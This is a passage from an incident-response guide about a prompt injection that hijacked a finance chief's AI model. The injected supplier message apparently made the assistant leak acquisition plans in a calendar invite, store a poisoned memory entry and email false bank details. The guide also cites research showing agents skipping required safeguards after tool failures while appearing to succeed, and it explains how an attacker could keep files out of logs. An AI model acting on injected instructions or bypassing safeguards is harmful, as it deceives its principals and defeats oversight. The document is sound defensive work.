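6. Warn recipients by another channel. Someone phones the accounts team, the outsider on the calendar invitation if that person is a known contact, and the real supplier, using numbers the company had before the attack. An email from the finance chief's address would look just like the fraudulent one, and a forwarding rule could hide the replies. The supplier's mailbox may also be in the attacker's hands, in which case an email there would alert him.

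The fifth step also appears in *Zlatko Unger, CISO Expert at Wiz, and the helpful assistant* (Cottone, 2026), which presents an exercise for the compliance-software company Vanta. In it, Unger, a security specialist, responds to an invented attack modelled on EchoLeak. When he learns that six malicious emails have reached six employees, he proposes tracing them by sender and origin, removing them from every inbox and blocking more. That would work if the attacker reused an address or server, but nobody can rule out a seventh email. Responders should also keep copies before they remove anything.

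Investigators may want an AI tool to help them read all this material. CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools too, so the company should run them in isolation. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a model's safety rules may also make it refuse to analyse malicious text, and they suggest arranging access to an alternative model beforehand.

### Why a new password may not be enough

Changing the finance chief's password may not cut off the assistant's access, because the assistant uses tokens instead of her password. When she connected it, the identity service issued an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and usually a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or months. Some services cancel these tokens when the password changes, while others cancel only some of them.

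An administrator should revoke the refresh tokens and the consent the executive gave to the application, and end her active sessions. An access token already in use may keep working until it expires, so the company should confirm that the mail service now rejects the assistant's requests instead of relying on a "disconnected" message.

How to contain the attack also depends on the type of identity the assistant uses. One example of containment in Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* is revoking an agent's managed identity, an account that belongs to the software. That would stop an agent that works under its own account, but it might not affect the finance chief's assistant, which uses her delegated authority.

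Changing the executive's password is a sensible precaution while theft remains a possible explanation. If nobody stole it, a new password doesn't address the cause of the attack, and the attacker's text would affect the assistant again once she reconnected it.

### Removing what the attacker left behind

An attack can persist in several places, some of which have nothing to do with the assistant's memory.

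| Where it persists | How it continues | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant memory | The assistant reads the entry before later tasks | Copy the memory, then delete the entry or restore an earlier version |
| Scheduled tasks | A stored prompt runs when the executive is away | Suspend all tasks and go through them with her |
| Mail rules | A rule forwards her mail or hides replies | Export the rules, then remove any she and her aide don't recognise |
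| New access grants | An application, delegate or shared link works without the assistant | Compare with the grants before the attack and revoke additions |
| Documents and calendar entries | The assistant reads the attacker's text again | Quarantine every copy, including summaries that repeat the instruction |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the assistant copied the hidden instruction into a meeting note on Monday, it could still read the instruction there on Thursday, even after responders remove the supplier's message. The forward trace from the message should therefore include everything the assistant wrote afterwards.

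CoSAI's playbook for memory injection is better than its general one. Software checks new memory entries for duplicates, unusual shifts in meaning and odd chains of reasoning. If an entry looks suspicious, responders cut off access to that part of the memory and isolate the session. They send the security team a snapshot of the memory, along with the logs and the requests that may have planted the entry. Analysts compare the entry with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel it, and reset the agent if the attack affected its planning. Finally, they record the incident. Taking the snapshot before deleting anything preserves the evidence.

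The playbook covers an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker with no direct access to an agent's memory uses ordinary-looking requests to make the agent store false reasoning. The stored text has no visible effect until someone asks about a particular subject. In one of CoSAI's examples, fabricated reasoning about a patient's treatment affected later answers about that patient. A poisoned entry in the finance chief's assistant might have no visible effect until she asks about one supplier.

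For this reason, the company should review everything the assistant has stored since 08:10 on the Monday, not just entries that look malicious. Later entries may derive from the first one. If the product keeps old versions of its memory, restoring Sunday's copy is simpler, but this works only if the attack began on Monday. The executive would lose nine days of stored preferences, which is a minor loss. Once the company has a copy of a bad entry, deleting it seems safer than relabelling it, because the model might still read a relabelled entry.

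Some assistants also draw on past conversations, so an empty memory page doesn't prove that the injected text is gone. The company should ask the vendor what else the assistant carries from one session to the next.

### How much to switch off

Switching off the assistant for the finance chief alone protects the account the attacker is known to have reached and doesn't disrupt anyone else's work. She can manage without it for a few days. But switching off only hers doesn't protect a colleague who received the same message.

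Shutting down the assistant across the company protects victims nobody has found yet. The case for it is strongest when the attack exploits a product flaw the vendor hasn't fixed, or when the company can't search its mailboxes quickly. But a shutdown is disruptive. In Cottone's exercise, thousands of employees use the assistant every hour. Unger hesitates to halt the business before he knows how many people the attack affects, and would narrow the assistant's permissions in the meantime. That is reasonable when the company knows of one victim, but harder to defend once there are six and the company can't account for what data left.

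Read-only access is a compromise that lets people keep asking the assistant questions but prevents it from changing anything or sending messages, including another false email to the accounts team. Data can still leave through features that appear only to read, as it did through an image address in EchoLeak and a web request in ShadowLeak. Read-only access therefore contains a leak only if the company also blocks web requests and stops answers from loading outside images. Even then, a hidden instruction could slant a summary.

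The invented company should probably switch the assistant off for the finance chief, and make it read-only in this stricter sense for other executives and the accounts team until the mailbox search is finished. It should switch the assistant off for everyone if other people's assistants have also read the message, or if the company can't enforce the read-only limits.

### Who can overrule an executive

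The finance chief may object to losing her assistant, perhaps for a good reason, such as a bid that closes that evening. In CoSAI's sample table of duties, the incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for taking the model offline. An engineer does the work, and the legal team advises. The table has no column for the assistant's user and doesn't cover what happens when she outranks the commander.

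Before an attack, the company should decide who can authorize containment. A security analyst who needs the finance chief's permission may lose hours waiting for her to leave a meeting, and in some companies the head of security reports to her. She is also a witness with an interest in the outcome, because the investigation will examine her decision to let the assistant send email without asking her.

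An email from the executive's address ordering the security team to turn the assistant back on could come from the attacker, so she must make any objection to the shutdown by phone or in person.

A workable rule would let the incident commander, or a named deputy, suspend any employee's assistant for 24 hours without the employee's consent. Only the chief executive could end the suspension early, after speaking to the commander and recording the reason. If the assistant belongs to the chief executive, the decision should go to the chair of the board or of its audit committee. The company should also offer the executive an aide or other help during the suspension, so that she has less reason to fight the decision or use an unapproved assistant on her phone.

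CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises for response teams. At least one should include an executive who objects, because responders may not enforce a rule they have never practiced if the finance chief argues against it.

### Experiments on rewinding an agent

It would be convenient to return the assistant to its state at 08:09 on the Monday. Zhuang and colleagues built a system that does something similar for agents working on software tasks. At each decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint

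*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the agent's context, meaning the text the model works from, and *s*ₜ is the state of the files in its workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files together and adds the note to the restored context.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks, most of them with seven or more requirements. With the model GPT-5.4, an ordinary agent completed 62.2% of the tasks, and one with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. They also took 50 runs that had already failed and let both agents continue from the same point. With AgentRewind, 30% of these runs then succeeded, compared with 8% for the ordinary agent. On another set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

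Leaving out any part of the restoration lowered the success rate. The rate fell to 43.9% when the system restored the context but not the files, which was worse than not rewinding at all. It was 65.9% when the system restored the files but not the context, and 51.2% without the notes.

These tests covered only an agent's own mistakes, and an attack would make several parts of the design less reliable. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) criticises AgentRewind for relying mainly on the agent to start a recovery, and for not checking whether the information it keeps is still valid. An assistant that is following an attacker's instructions may not request a rewind, and its note could carry those instructions into the restored context. After an injection, a person should choose the checkpoint and exclude any note the assistant wrote after reading the attacker's text. They should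 also remove the source message before the assistant resumes, or the assistant will read it again.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. In the finance chief's case, it would not recover the email or the digest.

### Assistants that work around a missing safeguard

After containment, some of an assistant's tools may no longer work. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents react when this happens. They use "recovery" to mean carrying on after a tool fails, not restoring a system after an attack, but their results are relevant to how a company should limit an assistant.

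Researchers gave seven models tasks with a required safeguard, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made the safeguard fail in some runs. In 50 of 756 runs, an agent lost the protection after a failure and continued anyway. It still completed the task in 39 of those runs, so a user who saw only the result would have thought nothing had gone wrong. Agents also skipped safeguards in about a third of the runs where nothing had failed. In a follow-up experiment, agents continued in 68 runs even after receiving a genuine notice that the check had not succeeded.

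Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, software that checks each sensitive action before it takes effect, whichever tool the agent uses. (One of the tracing methods compared with AgentTracer has the same name.) In a further 864 runs with four models, they compared agents without this check, agents whose actions it could only block, and agents that also received guidance on a safe alternative. There were 97 losses of protection without the check and none in the 576 runs scheduled with it. Guidance helped some models finish safely. Under service failures, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance as well.

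The zero is unsurprising, because a correctly placed gate should stop the actions it checks. But it can't stop actions taken through a tool that bypasses it. If the company disables only the tool for sending mail, for example, an assistant might send the same text in a calendar invitation. Several of the models are old, so the failure rates may not apply to current assistants. The study still supports putting limits in the mail and file services instead of in the assistant's instructions.

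Another experiment in the study tested permissions that changed after a plan was approved. Ma and colleagues scripted 448 cases involving files, uploads, databases and payments on a local test ledger. In each of two versions of the software, 112 final actions relied on outdated authority, for example because someone had revoked it. The version that relied on the earlier authorisation rejected none of these actions, while the version that checked again immediately before acting rejected all 112. No AI model chose the steps and no real bank was involved, so this is evidence about the design of the check, not about how an assistant handles payments. Anything the finance chief approved before the attack should therefore need fresh approval afterwards.

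### Actions that nobody can take back

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. It distinguishes reversing a stored fact, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Methods for undoing outside effects are even rarer.

| What happened | What the company can do | What may remain |
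|---|---|---|
| The assistant stored a line in its memory | Delete the line after copying it | Advice or actions the line has influenced since Monday |
| It put the digest in an invitation | Remove the text and cancel the event | Anything the outsider read or copied |
| It emailed new bank details | Correct them by phone and remove the email from company mailboxes | Changes staff have already made to payment records |
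| Staff paid the fraudulent account, if they did | Ask the bank at once to stop or recall the payment | A loss, if the recipient has moved the money |

The best available remedy for most outside effects is a compensating action, a new step that offsets the original one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Planarian that records such actions for remote changes and carries them out on rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. For example, a company can send a correction for a false email, but it has no way to compensate for a competitor having read its acquisition plans.

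Compensation can also cause new errors. According to the same study, restoring a checkpoint may repeat an outside action unless the system has recorded which actions already took effect. Retrying after an unclear response can also repeat an action. If the finance chief's company doesn't know whether the bank stopped a payment, it should get confirmation before paying the real supplier. A person should make that decision while the assistant stays disconnected.

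### Tests before access returns

A fix for one attack may change the assistant's behaviour elsewhere, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks before it returns to use. CoSAI adds attempts to reproduce the attack, a phased return with closer monitoring, and approval from leadership at the main stages. Neither gives a pass mark. For the finance chief, the company could require all of these results:

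- The mail, calendar and file services refuse requests made with the old tokens.
- Someone has explained every memory entry, scheduled task, mail rule and access grant added since the Monday, and a second check a week later finds nothing new.
- With its tools disconnected, the assistant proposes no harmful action when it reads the supplier's message, reworded versions of it, or a version with a false account number and no instruction.
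- It also behaves normally when asked about the supplier, the acquisition and payments, since a poisoned memory entry may respond only to certain subjects.
- If someone deliberately disables the approval step for outgoing mail, the mail service sends nothing.
- Each harmless test action appears in the audit log within a day.
- The assistant still summarises mail and finds files correctly.

Testing with reworded messages matters because Radware defeated OpenAI's first repair with a new version of its attack. As with the replay test, a few clean runs are weak evidence that the repair works. No realistic number of runs can rule out a new attack, so the company should give more weight to whether the mail service blocks an unapproved message than to whether the assistant tries to send one.

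Access can then return in stages. The assistant might start with the calendar, then read internal mail, then read mail from outsiders, and later prepare drafts for the finance chief to send. Each stage should last long enough for someone to review its logs, and the incident commander should approve the next one. Permission to send messages without approval should come last, if it returns at all. The accounts team should still confirm any change of bank details by phone.

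## Estimating the damage from incomplete records

Once the finance chief's assistant has been shut off, her board will ask how much data the attacker got. Incomplete logs rarely support a single number, but investigators can set limits on the amount by distinguishing between reachable, accessed and disclosed data.

### Upper and lower limits

The data the assistant could open during the attack sets an upper limit on how much was exposed. If it could open 40,000 emails, files and calendar entries, at most 40,000 were exposed. Investigators need the permissions as they stood at the time, because an administrator may have tightened the executive's access since.

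Incomplete logs give only a minimum count of the files the assistant opened. The audit log for Monday's session lists 120 files, and the provider's retrieval records, which show what the assistant's software fetched for the model, list 90. Since 72 files appear in both, the assistant opened at least 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 files. The only confirmed disclosure is the digest in the calendar invitation. Later sessions need their own counts, because the line in the assistant's memory may have led it to open more files.

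A range from 138 to 40,000 reflects the evidence but is too wide to be of much use to a board. Usage records may narrow it. Suppose the provider recorded 600,000 input tokens for the session, and her files average 3,000 tokens each. The assistant could then have read at most about 200 files in full. The number read in full is probably lower, because the total counts the same text again each time the model processes it. But if the assistant read only the first page of each file, it could have opened many more than 200.

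The assistant could also have disclosed data without opening any files that morning, because it may have stored facts from the acquisition files in its memory weeks earlier. Investigators should therefore count the contents of its memory as accessed data.

### What a summary gives away

Suppose the digest is 300 words long and gives the target company's name, the most the finance chief's company will pay, the date of the bid and a legal weakness its lawyers have found. The assistant may have drawn on 40 files to write it. None of those files left the company, so a count of stolen files would be zero. An attacker who copied a hundred old invoices would do far less harm, even though the count would be 100.

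Data-loss filters, which check outgoing material for confidential content, can fail for the same reason. They typically look for sensitivity labels, recognisable patterns such as card numbers, or passages copied from protected documents. A reworded summary may contain none of these. The maximum price, a single number, would fit in a web address.

If investigators have the digest, they should list the facts in it rather than the files it was drawn from. For each fact, they can ask who could profit from it, how long it will stay valuable, and whether the company can make it worthless, for example by changing its bid. They should also check each fact against the original files, since the model may have got some wrong. If the attacker or the executive's aide has deleted the invitation and no copy survives, the 138 files show only what the digest could have contained.

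### Estimating the files that neither record contains

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much is missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch are already marked. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that others have used the method to estimate the number of faults in a large body of software.

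For the finance chief's files, the two lists overlap like this:

| | In the provider's records | Not in the provider's records |
|---|---|---|
| In the audit log | 72 | 48 |
| Not in the audit log | 18 | Unknown |

The provider's records contain 72 of the 120 files in the audit log, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all the files the assistant opened, then their 90 files are 60% of the total:

*N* = 120 × 90 / 72 = 150

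Subtracting the 138 known files from the estimated total of about 150 leaves about 12 that appear in neither record. The standard small-sample version of the formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to estimate unreported infections, also gives about 150, with a 95% interval of roughly 140 to 160.

That interval allows only for chance. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out several other conditions the method depends on. Investigators must match entries correctly across the two lists. If renamed files caused them to miss six matches, the estimate would rise from 150 to about 164. Both lists must cover the same fixed set of files, here those opened in Monday's session. Every file must have the same chance of appearing in a given list, and its presence in one list must not affect its chance of being in the other.

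Independence, the last condition, is the most likely to fail. Suppose the assistant also read 60 email attachments through a feature that neither system logs. The table would not change and the estimate would still be 150, but the true total would be about 210. A shared cause of missing entries makes the estimate too low, and investigators can't detect the error from the two lists.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows how to test the effect of dependence between the two records. Of the files in the provider's records, 72 are also in the audit log and 18 are not, so the odds of being in the log are 4 to 1. If the two records are independent, the odds are the same for files missing from the provider's records. The log contains 48 of those files, which implies that 12 are in neither record. If the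 odds for those files are instead ξ times as high, the number in neither record is 12/ξ.

| ξ | Files in neither record | Total opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 12 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 162 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 258 |

Investigators cannot tell from the logs which row is right. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much this can matter, using four lists of civilian deaths in the Kosovo war that together name 4,400 people. They estimate 9,691 deaths under one assumption about how the lists relate and 16,941 under another.

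A third list would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether two depend on each other. It describes dependence as strongly suspected in French hospital data, where the same doctors often code a diagnosis and report it elsewhere. Similarly, one piece of the provider's software might feed both of the finance chief's logs. A separate log from the file-storage service would be a good third source, but some products don't produce one when an assistant opens a file.

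Without a third list, investigators can report a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes a method that needs only limits on the dependence. If the investigators could defend a ξ between 0.1 and 1, the total would lie between 150 and 258, before allowing for chance. The usage records would make the upper part of that range unlikely, provided the assistant read the files in full.

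An attacker who tries to hide which files he accessed can make the estimate worthless. If he knows a wording that keeps files out of both records, he will probably use it for the files he wants most. He can also have the assistant open 500 harmless files that appear in both records. This raises the overlap from 72 to 572 and lowers the estimated number of missing files from 12 to about 1.5, although the actual number has not changed.

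Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise giving no estimate when nobody can justify the assumption behind it. That probably applies here, since the attacker's text controlled the assistant while the systems wrote the logs. The finance chief's figures illustrate the method but don't establish it as a forensic test for AI logs. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses the method better, comparing two ways of finding relevant markets to diagnose what they miss rather than to estimate a total. Here the audit log lacks 18 of the 90 files in the provider's records, or a fifth of them. This finding doesn't require the two records to be independent, and it shows that a file's absence from the audit log proves little.

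### Harm to records and decisions

An attacker can do serious damage without taking any data, for example by using the assistant to change a spreadsheet or a contact's phone number, or to send staff a false instruction, as happened with the supplier's bank details.

Investigators can look for altered records by comparing current files, contacts and calendar entries with copies from before 08:10 on the Monday. Changes that staff made in response to a false message are harder to spot. A clerk who updated the supplier's bank details did so under his own name and in the normal way, so the change looks routine in the payment system. The investigators should list every message the assistant sent, ask each recipient what they did in response, and then ask anyone they passed the message on to.

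The finance chief also spent nine days reading the assistant's summaries and acting on them. The injected text, or the line in memory, may have slanted some of them. To find the decisions at risk, an aide can go through her calendar, approvals, sent mail and meeting minutes, and match each decision to anything the assistant told her beforehand. The list might look like this:

| Decision | What she relied on | How to recheck it | Whether the company can change it |
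|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the acquisition offer at its current price | A summary of the advisers' report | Compare the summary with the full report | Yes, until the bid closes |
| Renewed a supplier's contract | A summary of three quotes | Read the quotes | Perhaps, at a cost |
| Didn't answer a lender's question | A mail summary that left the question out | Search for messages the assistant marked as read | Depends on the lender's deadline |

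The lender's question is easy to miss because the assistant never told the executive about it, so she made no decision about it. Investigators who check only her actions will overlook what she would have done had she known.

The company should first review the decisions with the nearest deadlines. For each, someone who hasn't seen the assistant's summary should read the original material and write down a conclusion before learning what the executive decided. If their conclusions differ, the company has a good reason to reopen the decision.

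The company still doesn't have proof that the summary changed the finance chief's mind. She might have kept the offer unchanged even after reading the full report, because she doubted the advisers or wanted to save cash. A replay test can rerun the assistant, but it can't repeat her decision. Asking her is not much better, since she now knows about the attack, may know how the decision turned out, and has a motive to blame the summary for a bad decision. The company can establish that the summary was false, that she read it, and that the error was relevant to her choice, but nobody can observe what she would have decided otherwise.

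### What "no evidence of access" means

A company may search its records and announce that it found no evidence of access. The consultancy McKinsey did so in March 2026, in a case involving its internal AI platform, Lilli. A database flaw caused the incident, not prompt injection, but the dispute over it shows how differently two parties can describe the same incident.

CodeWall, a security firm, pointed an automated attack agent at Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found 22 programming interfaces that required no sign-in. One of them inserted field names from a request straight into a database command, which allowed SQL injection. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read from and write to the whole production database, which it says included 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts.

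McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that its investigation "identified no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorised third party. It adds that a leading outside forensics firm supported the investigation.

Security analyst Edward Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026) argues that CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be true. CodeWall emphasised what its agent could reach, while McKinsey described what its investigators found had been accessed. Kiledjian also notes that CodeWall didn't make clear whether its figures counted records the agent had retrieved or came from the database's own totals. For example, the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that CodeWall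 claimed to have seen a list of 728,000 file names, but a person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and were "never at risk".

McKinsey's statement also covers only client data. It doesn't contradict CodeWall's claims that live data came back, including an employee's identifier, and that the agent could read individual employees' search histories. Nor does it mention Lilli's standing instructions, which CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten to distort financial advice, or to slip confidential information into answers that consultants might paste into clients' documents. CodeWall claims such a change would leave no trace in the logs. Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because any trace would depend on what the database logged and whether McKinsey kept old versions.

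McKinsey's statement doesn't specify which records the investigators searched or how far back they went. CodeWall says Lilli had been running for more than two years. If the flaw existed for much of that time, ruling out earlier intruders would require records from the whole period. McKinsey published its statement ten days after CodeWall's first report, which is quick for such a search, though the company may have had good logs.

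Other accounts then changed the wording. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) states flatly that "no client data was compromised". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says McKinsey reported no evidence of access to client data "beyond the researcher's test", which wrongly implies that McKinsey had found such access during the test. The finance chief's company should keep its investigators' exact wording when it writes to the board, since a small edit can turn a statement that they found no evidence of access into an assurance that there was none.

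IPS News' *How to decode a data breach notice* advises readers to ask how a company reached a finding of "no evidence". The finding means something if access would have left a record, the company kept that record for the whole period, the attacker couldn't alter it, and someone searched it competently. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on data breach notification examples* describes draft European guidelines that recommend copying logs to a central server and perhaps signing or time-stamping entries. These measures would help show whether someone had changed a log, but not whether a system had failed to write an entry. Rapid7 (2015), a security company, adds that an organisation can make strong statements after a breach only if it was already collecting the evidence, which means assuming in advance that a breach will happen.

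The conditions affect how much investigators can learn from a file's absence from the finance chief's two logs. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the assistant opened a particular board paper, and then find the paper in neither log. If the logs are independent, 12 of the estimated 150 opened files are missing from both, so an opened file has only an 8% chance of being missing from both. The chance that the assistant opened the board paper then falls to about 3%. If ξ is 0.1, nearly half of the opened files are missing from both, and the chance falls only to about 17%. If the attacker could keep chosen files out of both logs, investigators can learn almost nothing from the board paper's absence.

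### Whether to treat everything reachable as lost

Some people would avoid these calculations by assuming that the attacker took everything within reach. This is cautious, and it keeps a company from benefiting from poor logs. Manatt's *GDPR*, a law firm's account of European guidelines, says that a company with too little log data may have to assume, when assessing the risk, that personal data was accessed. The assumption also protects people whose data the attacker may have taken, because they can't change their passwords or watch their bank accounts unless someone warns them.

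But in the finance chief's case, it would mean declaring 40,000 items lost based on 138 known files. The company might warn thousands of people needlessly, and the few in real danger could ignore a warning that looks like all the others. It might also abandon an acquisition that the attacker knows little about. The measure would depend almost entirely on the executive's seniority, so two attacks that took very different amounts of data from her account would appear equally bad.

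The company should decide separately what to protect and what to report. It can easily replace every password and access key the assistant could reach, without telling the board that the attacker obtained them all. For material that is harder to protect, such as the acquisition plan, it should base its decision on the digest, the 138 files and the likely gaps in the logs. If it has no usable logs for the session, it has little basis for ruling anything out, and treating all reachable data as possibly lost is much more reasonable.

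### A model damage statement

*Rant new rule no waffling* (2010), a DataBreaches.net post, argues that a company that knows it had a breach should say so without "may have", and that one that can't tell should admit it and explain why. The same rule applies to statements about the extent of the damage. The statement below assumes that investigators have recovered the digest, obtained a strong positive result from a replay test, and confirmed with the bank that no money went out.

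> In a breach on Monday, the finance chief's assistant opened at least 138 files and put a 300-word digest of our acquisition plans, including our maximum price, in a calendar invitation that an outsider could see. It also stored a line in its own memory and emailed false bank details to the accounts team, but our bank confirms that we made no payment to that account. A hidden instruction in a supplier's message very probably caused these actions. The outsider has probably read the digest, and we are assuming he knows our maximum price. Each of our two records lists files that the other lacks, so the assistant probably opened some that neither lists. We estimate roughly 12 of these, but the number could be much higher if the same fault affected both records or the attacker hid some files. We cannot establish the full number of files opened, or whether the outsider passed the digest on. The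 finance chief may have based three decisions on misleading or incomplete summaries. Colleagues are rechecking those decisions against the original documents, though we cannot know what she would have decided with accurate summaries.

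## Reporting duties and decisions when an executive is the victim

The finance chief's company may need weeks to complete its damage statement, but some of its legal deadlines fall within days. Each law counts its deadline from a different moment and requires a different degree of certainty, so the company may have to notify a data regulator before it knows whether it must tell its shareholders.

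### What starts each clock

US-listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form gives a company four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the attack.

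A company could exploit this by putting off the decision, so it must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. In its release adopting the rule, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) explains that a company may know enough to decide before its investigation ends, for example if attackers reached its most important information. Not knowing the full extent of an incident doesn't justify waiting. The SEC also declined to set a financial threshold, because damage to a company's reputation or competitiveness can be material too. The leak of the finance chief's maximum price could therefore be material even though no money left the company.

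The filing describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. If some of this is still unknown, the company says so and amends the filing later. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the rule, cites River Financial Corp, which filed on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times in the next five weeks. A company that hasn't yet decided whether an incident is material can disclose it voluntarily under Item 8.01. If the company later finds the incident material, it must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

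ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that five banking and business associations asked the SEC in April to repeal Item 1.05. The SEC has also published a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* that seeks the same thing. Neither request changes the rule. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a broad programme of deregulation, with final rules on some proposals expected in early 2027. Item 1.05 therefore appears to be in force in December 2026, but a company should check again before relying on it next year.

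The notification period starts earlier under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 33 gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company can investigate briefly to establish this, but it can't wait for a complete account before notifying the regulator. Article 33 lets it supply the information in stages. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell them without undue delay.

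The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Lawyer Tim Hickman, quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make little difference because first reports will still be very general. On 20 August 2026, the proposal was awaiting a committee decision and the 72-hour limit still applied, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the change, so the limit in December is almost certainly 72 hours.

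NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. It requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning contains little more than whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. An incident can be significant before any harm occurs if it is capable of causing severe disruption or financial loss. National laws put the directive into effect and may add details. A compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May would amend NIS2 along with the GDPR, and the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a single reporting point for cybersecurity and data incidents. Both appear to still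 be proposals.

HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, applies to health providers, insurers and the firms that handle patient data for them. Its breach rule presumes that any access, use or disclosure the law doesn't permit is a breach, unless the company shows a low probability that someone compromised the information. The assessment must consider at least these factors:

- what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients
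- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the company has reduced the risk

The company must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovering the breach. A breach also counts as discovered on the day the company would have known of it with reasonable diligence. If the assistant's log flagged an injection on a Monday and nobody looked, a regulator could argue that the 60 days began that day. The US health department adopted the presumption of breach in its present form in 2013, and counsel should confirm the current text before relying on any date.

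### Who bears the burden when records are missing

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Effect of missing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company finds the incident material | Four business days | The company must decide on what it knows, but the SEC would have to prove a violation |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The company is reasonably certain of a personal data breach | 72 hours | The company must notify unless it can show that a risk to people is unlikely |
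| NIS2 | The company learns of a significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Possible severe harm is enough, so gaps favour reporting |
| HIPAA | The company discovers the breach, or should have | No more than 60 days | The company must overcome the presumption of a breach |

HIPAA is the hardest of these rules for a company with poor logs to satisfy. It doesn't specify what percentage counts as a low probability of compromise. If the board paper missing from both of the finance chief's logs had been a list of patients, the company would have to persuade the regulator that the earlier 3% estimate was right and the 17% estimate was wrong, and it couldn't show that from the two logs.

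However, the presumption applies only once there has been an unpermitted access, use or disclosure, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover files the assistant was merely able to open. The health department's ransomware guidance weakens that argument somewhat, because it treats files that an attacker has encrypted as acquired, on the grounds that he has taken control of them. A regulator might say the same of files under a hijacked assistant's control, but having the right to open a file is quite different from having encrypted it.

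The GDPR also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that a risk to people is unlikely. A company that deletes its executives' conversations to protect itself in litigation loses evidence it may need to do this. Under the SEC's rule, missing records don't create a presumption that the incident is material. But the SEC says companies should resolve doubts about how important information is in favour of investors, so a company can't use missing records as a reason not to disclose.

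### The finance chief's deadlines

The accounts team's question about the bank details probably isn't enough to make the company aware of a personal data breach, because it might point to an ordinary forged invoice. The dates below assume that:

- by 10:00 on the second Wednesday, an administrator has confirmed that the assistant sent the email and opened files about identifiable people on an outsider's instructions
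- the GDPR covers those people's data, the company decides how to use the data, and it can't show that a risk to them is unlikely
- the company files Form 8-K, and its board finds the incident material on Friday
- no US federal holiday falls in the following week

| Time | What is due |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:00 | NIS2 early warning, if the directive covers the company and the incident is significant |
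| Saturday, 10:00 | GDPR notification, and the fuller NIS2 notification |
| The next Thursday | Form 8-K |

Weekend hours count towards the GDPR's 72-hour limit, so the company can't leave the notification until Monday. For the 8-K, WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) counts the first business day after the finding as day one, which makes Monday day one and Thursday day four. The company must begin submitting the form by 5:30 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday, or the SEC will treat it as filed on Friday. WilmerHale notes that no extension is available. If the files contained patient data that HIPAA covers, the company would have at most 60 days from Wednesday to notify the patients, assuming it couldn't reasonably have found the breach sooner.

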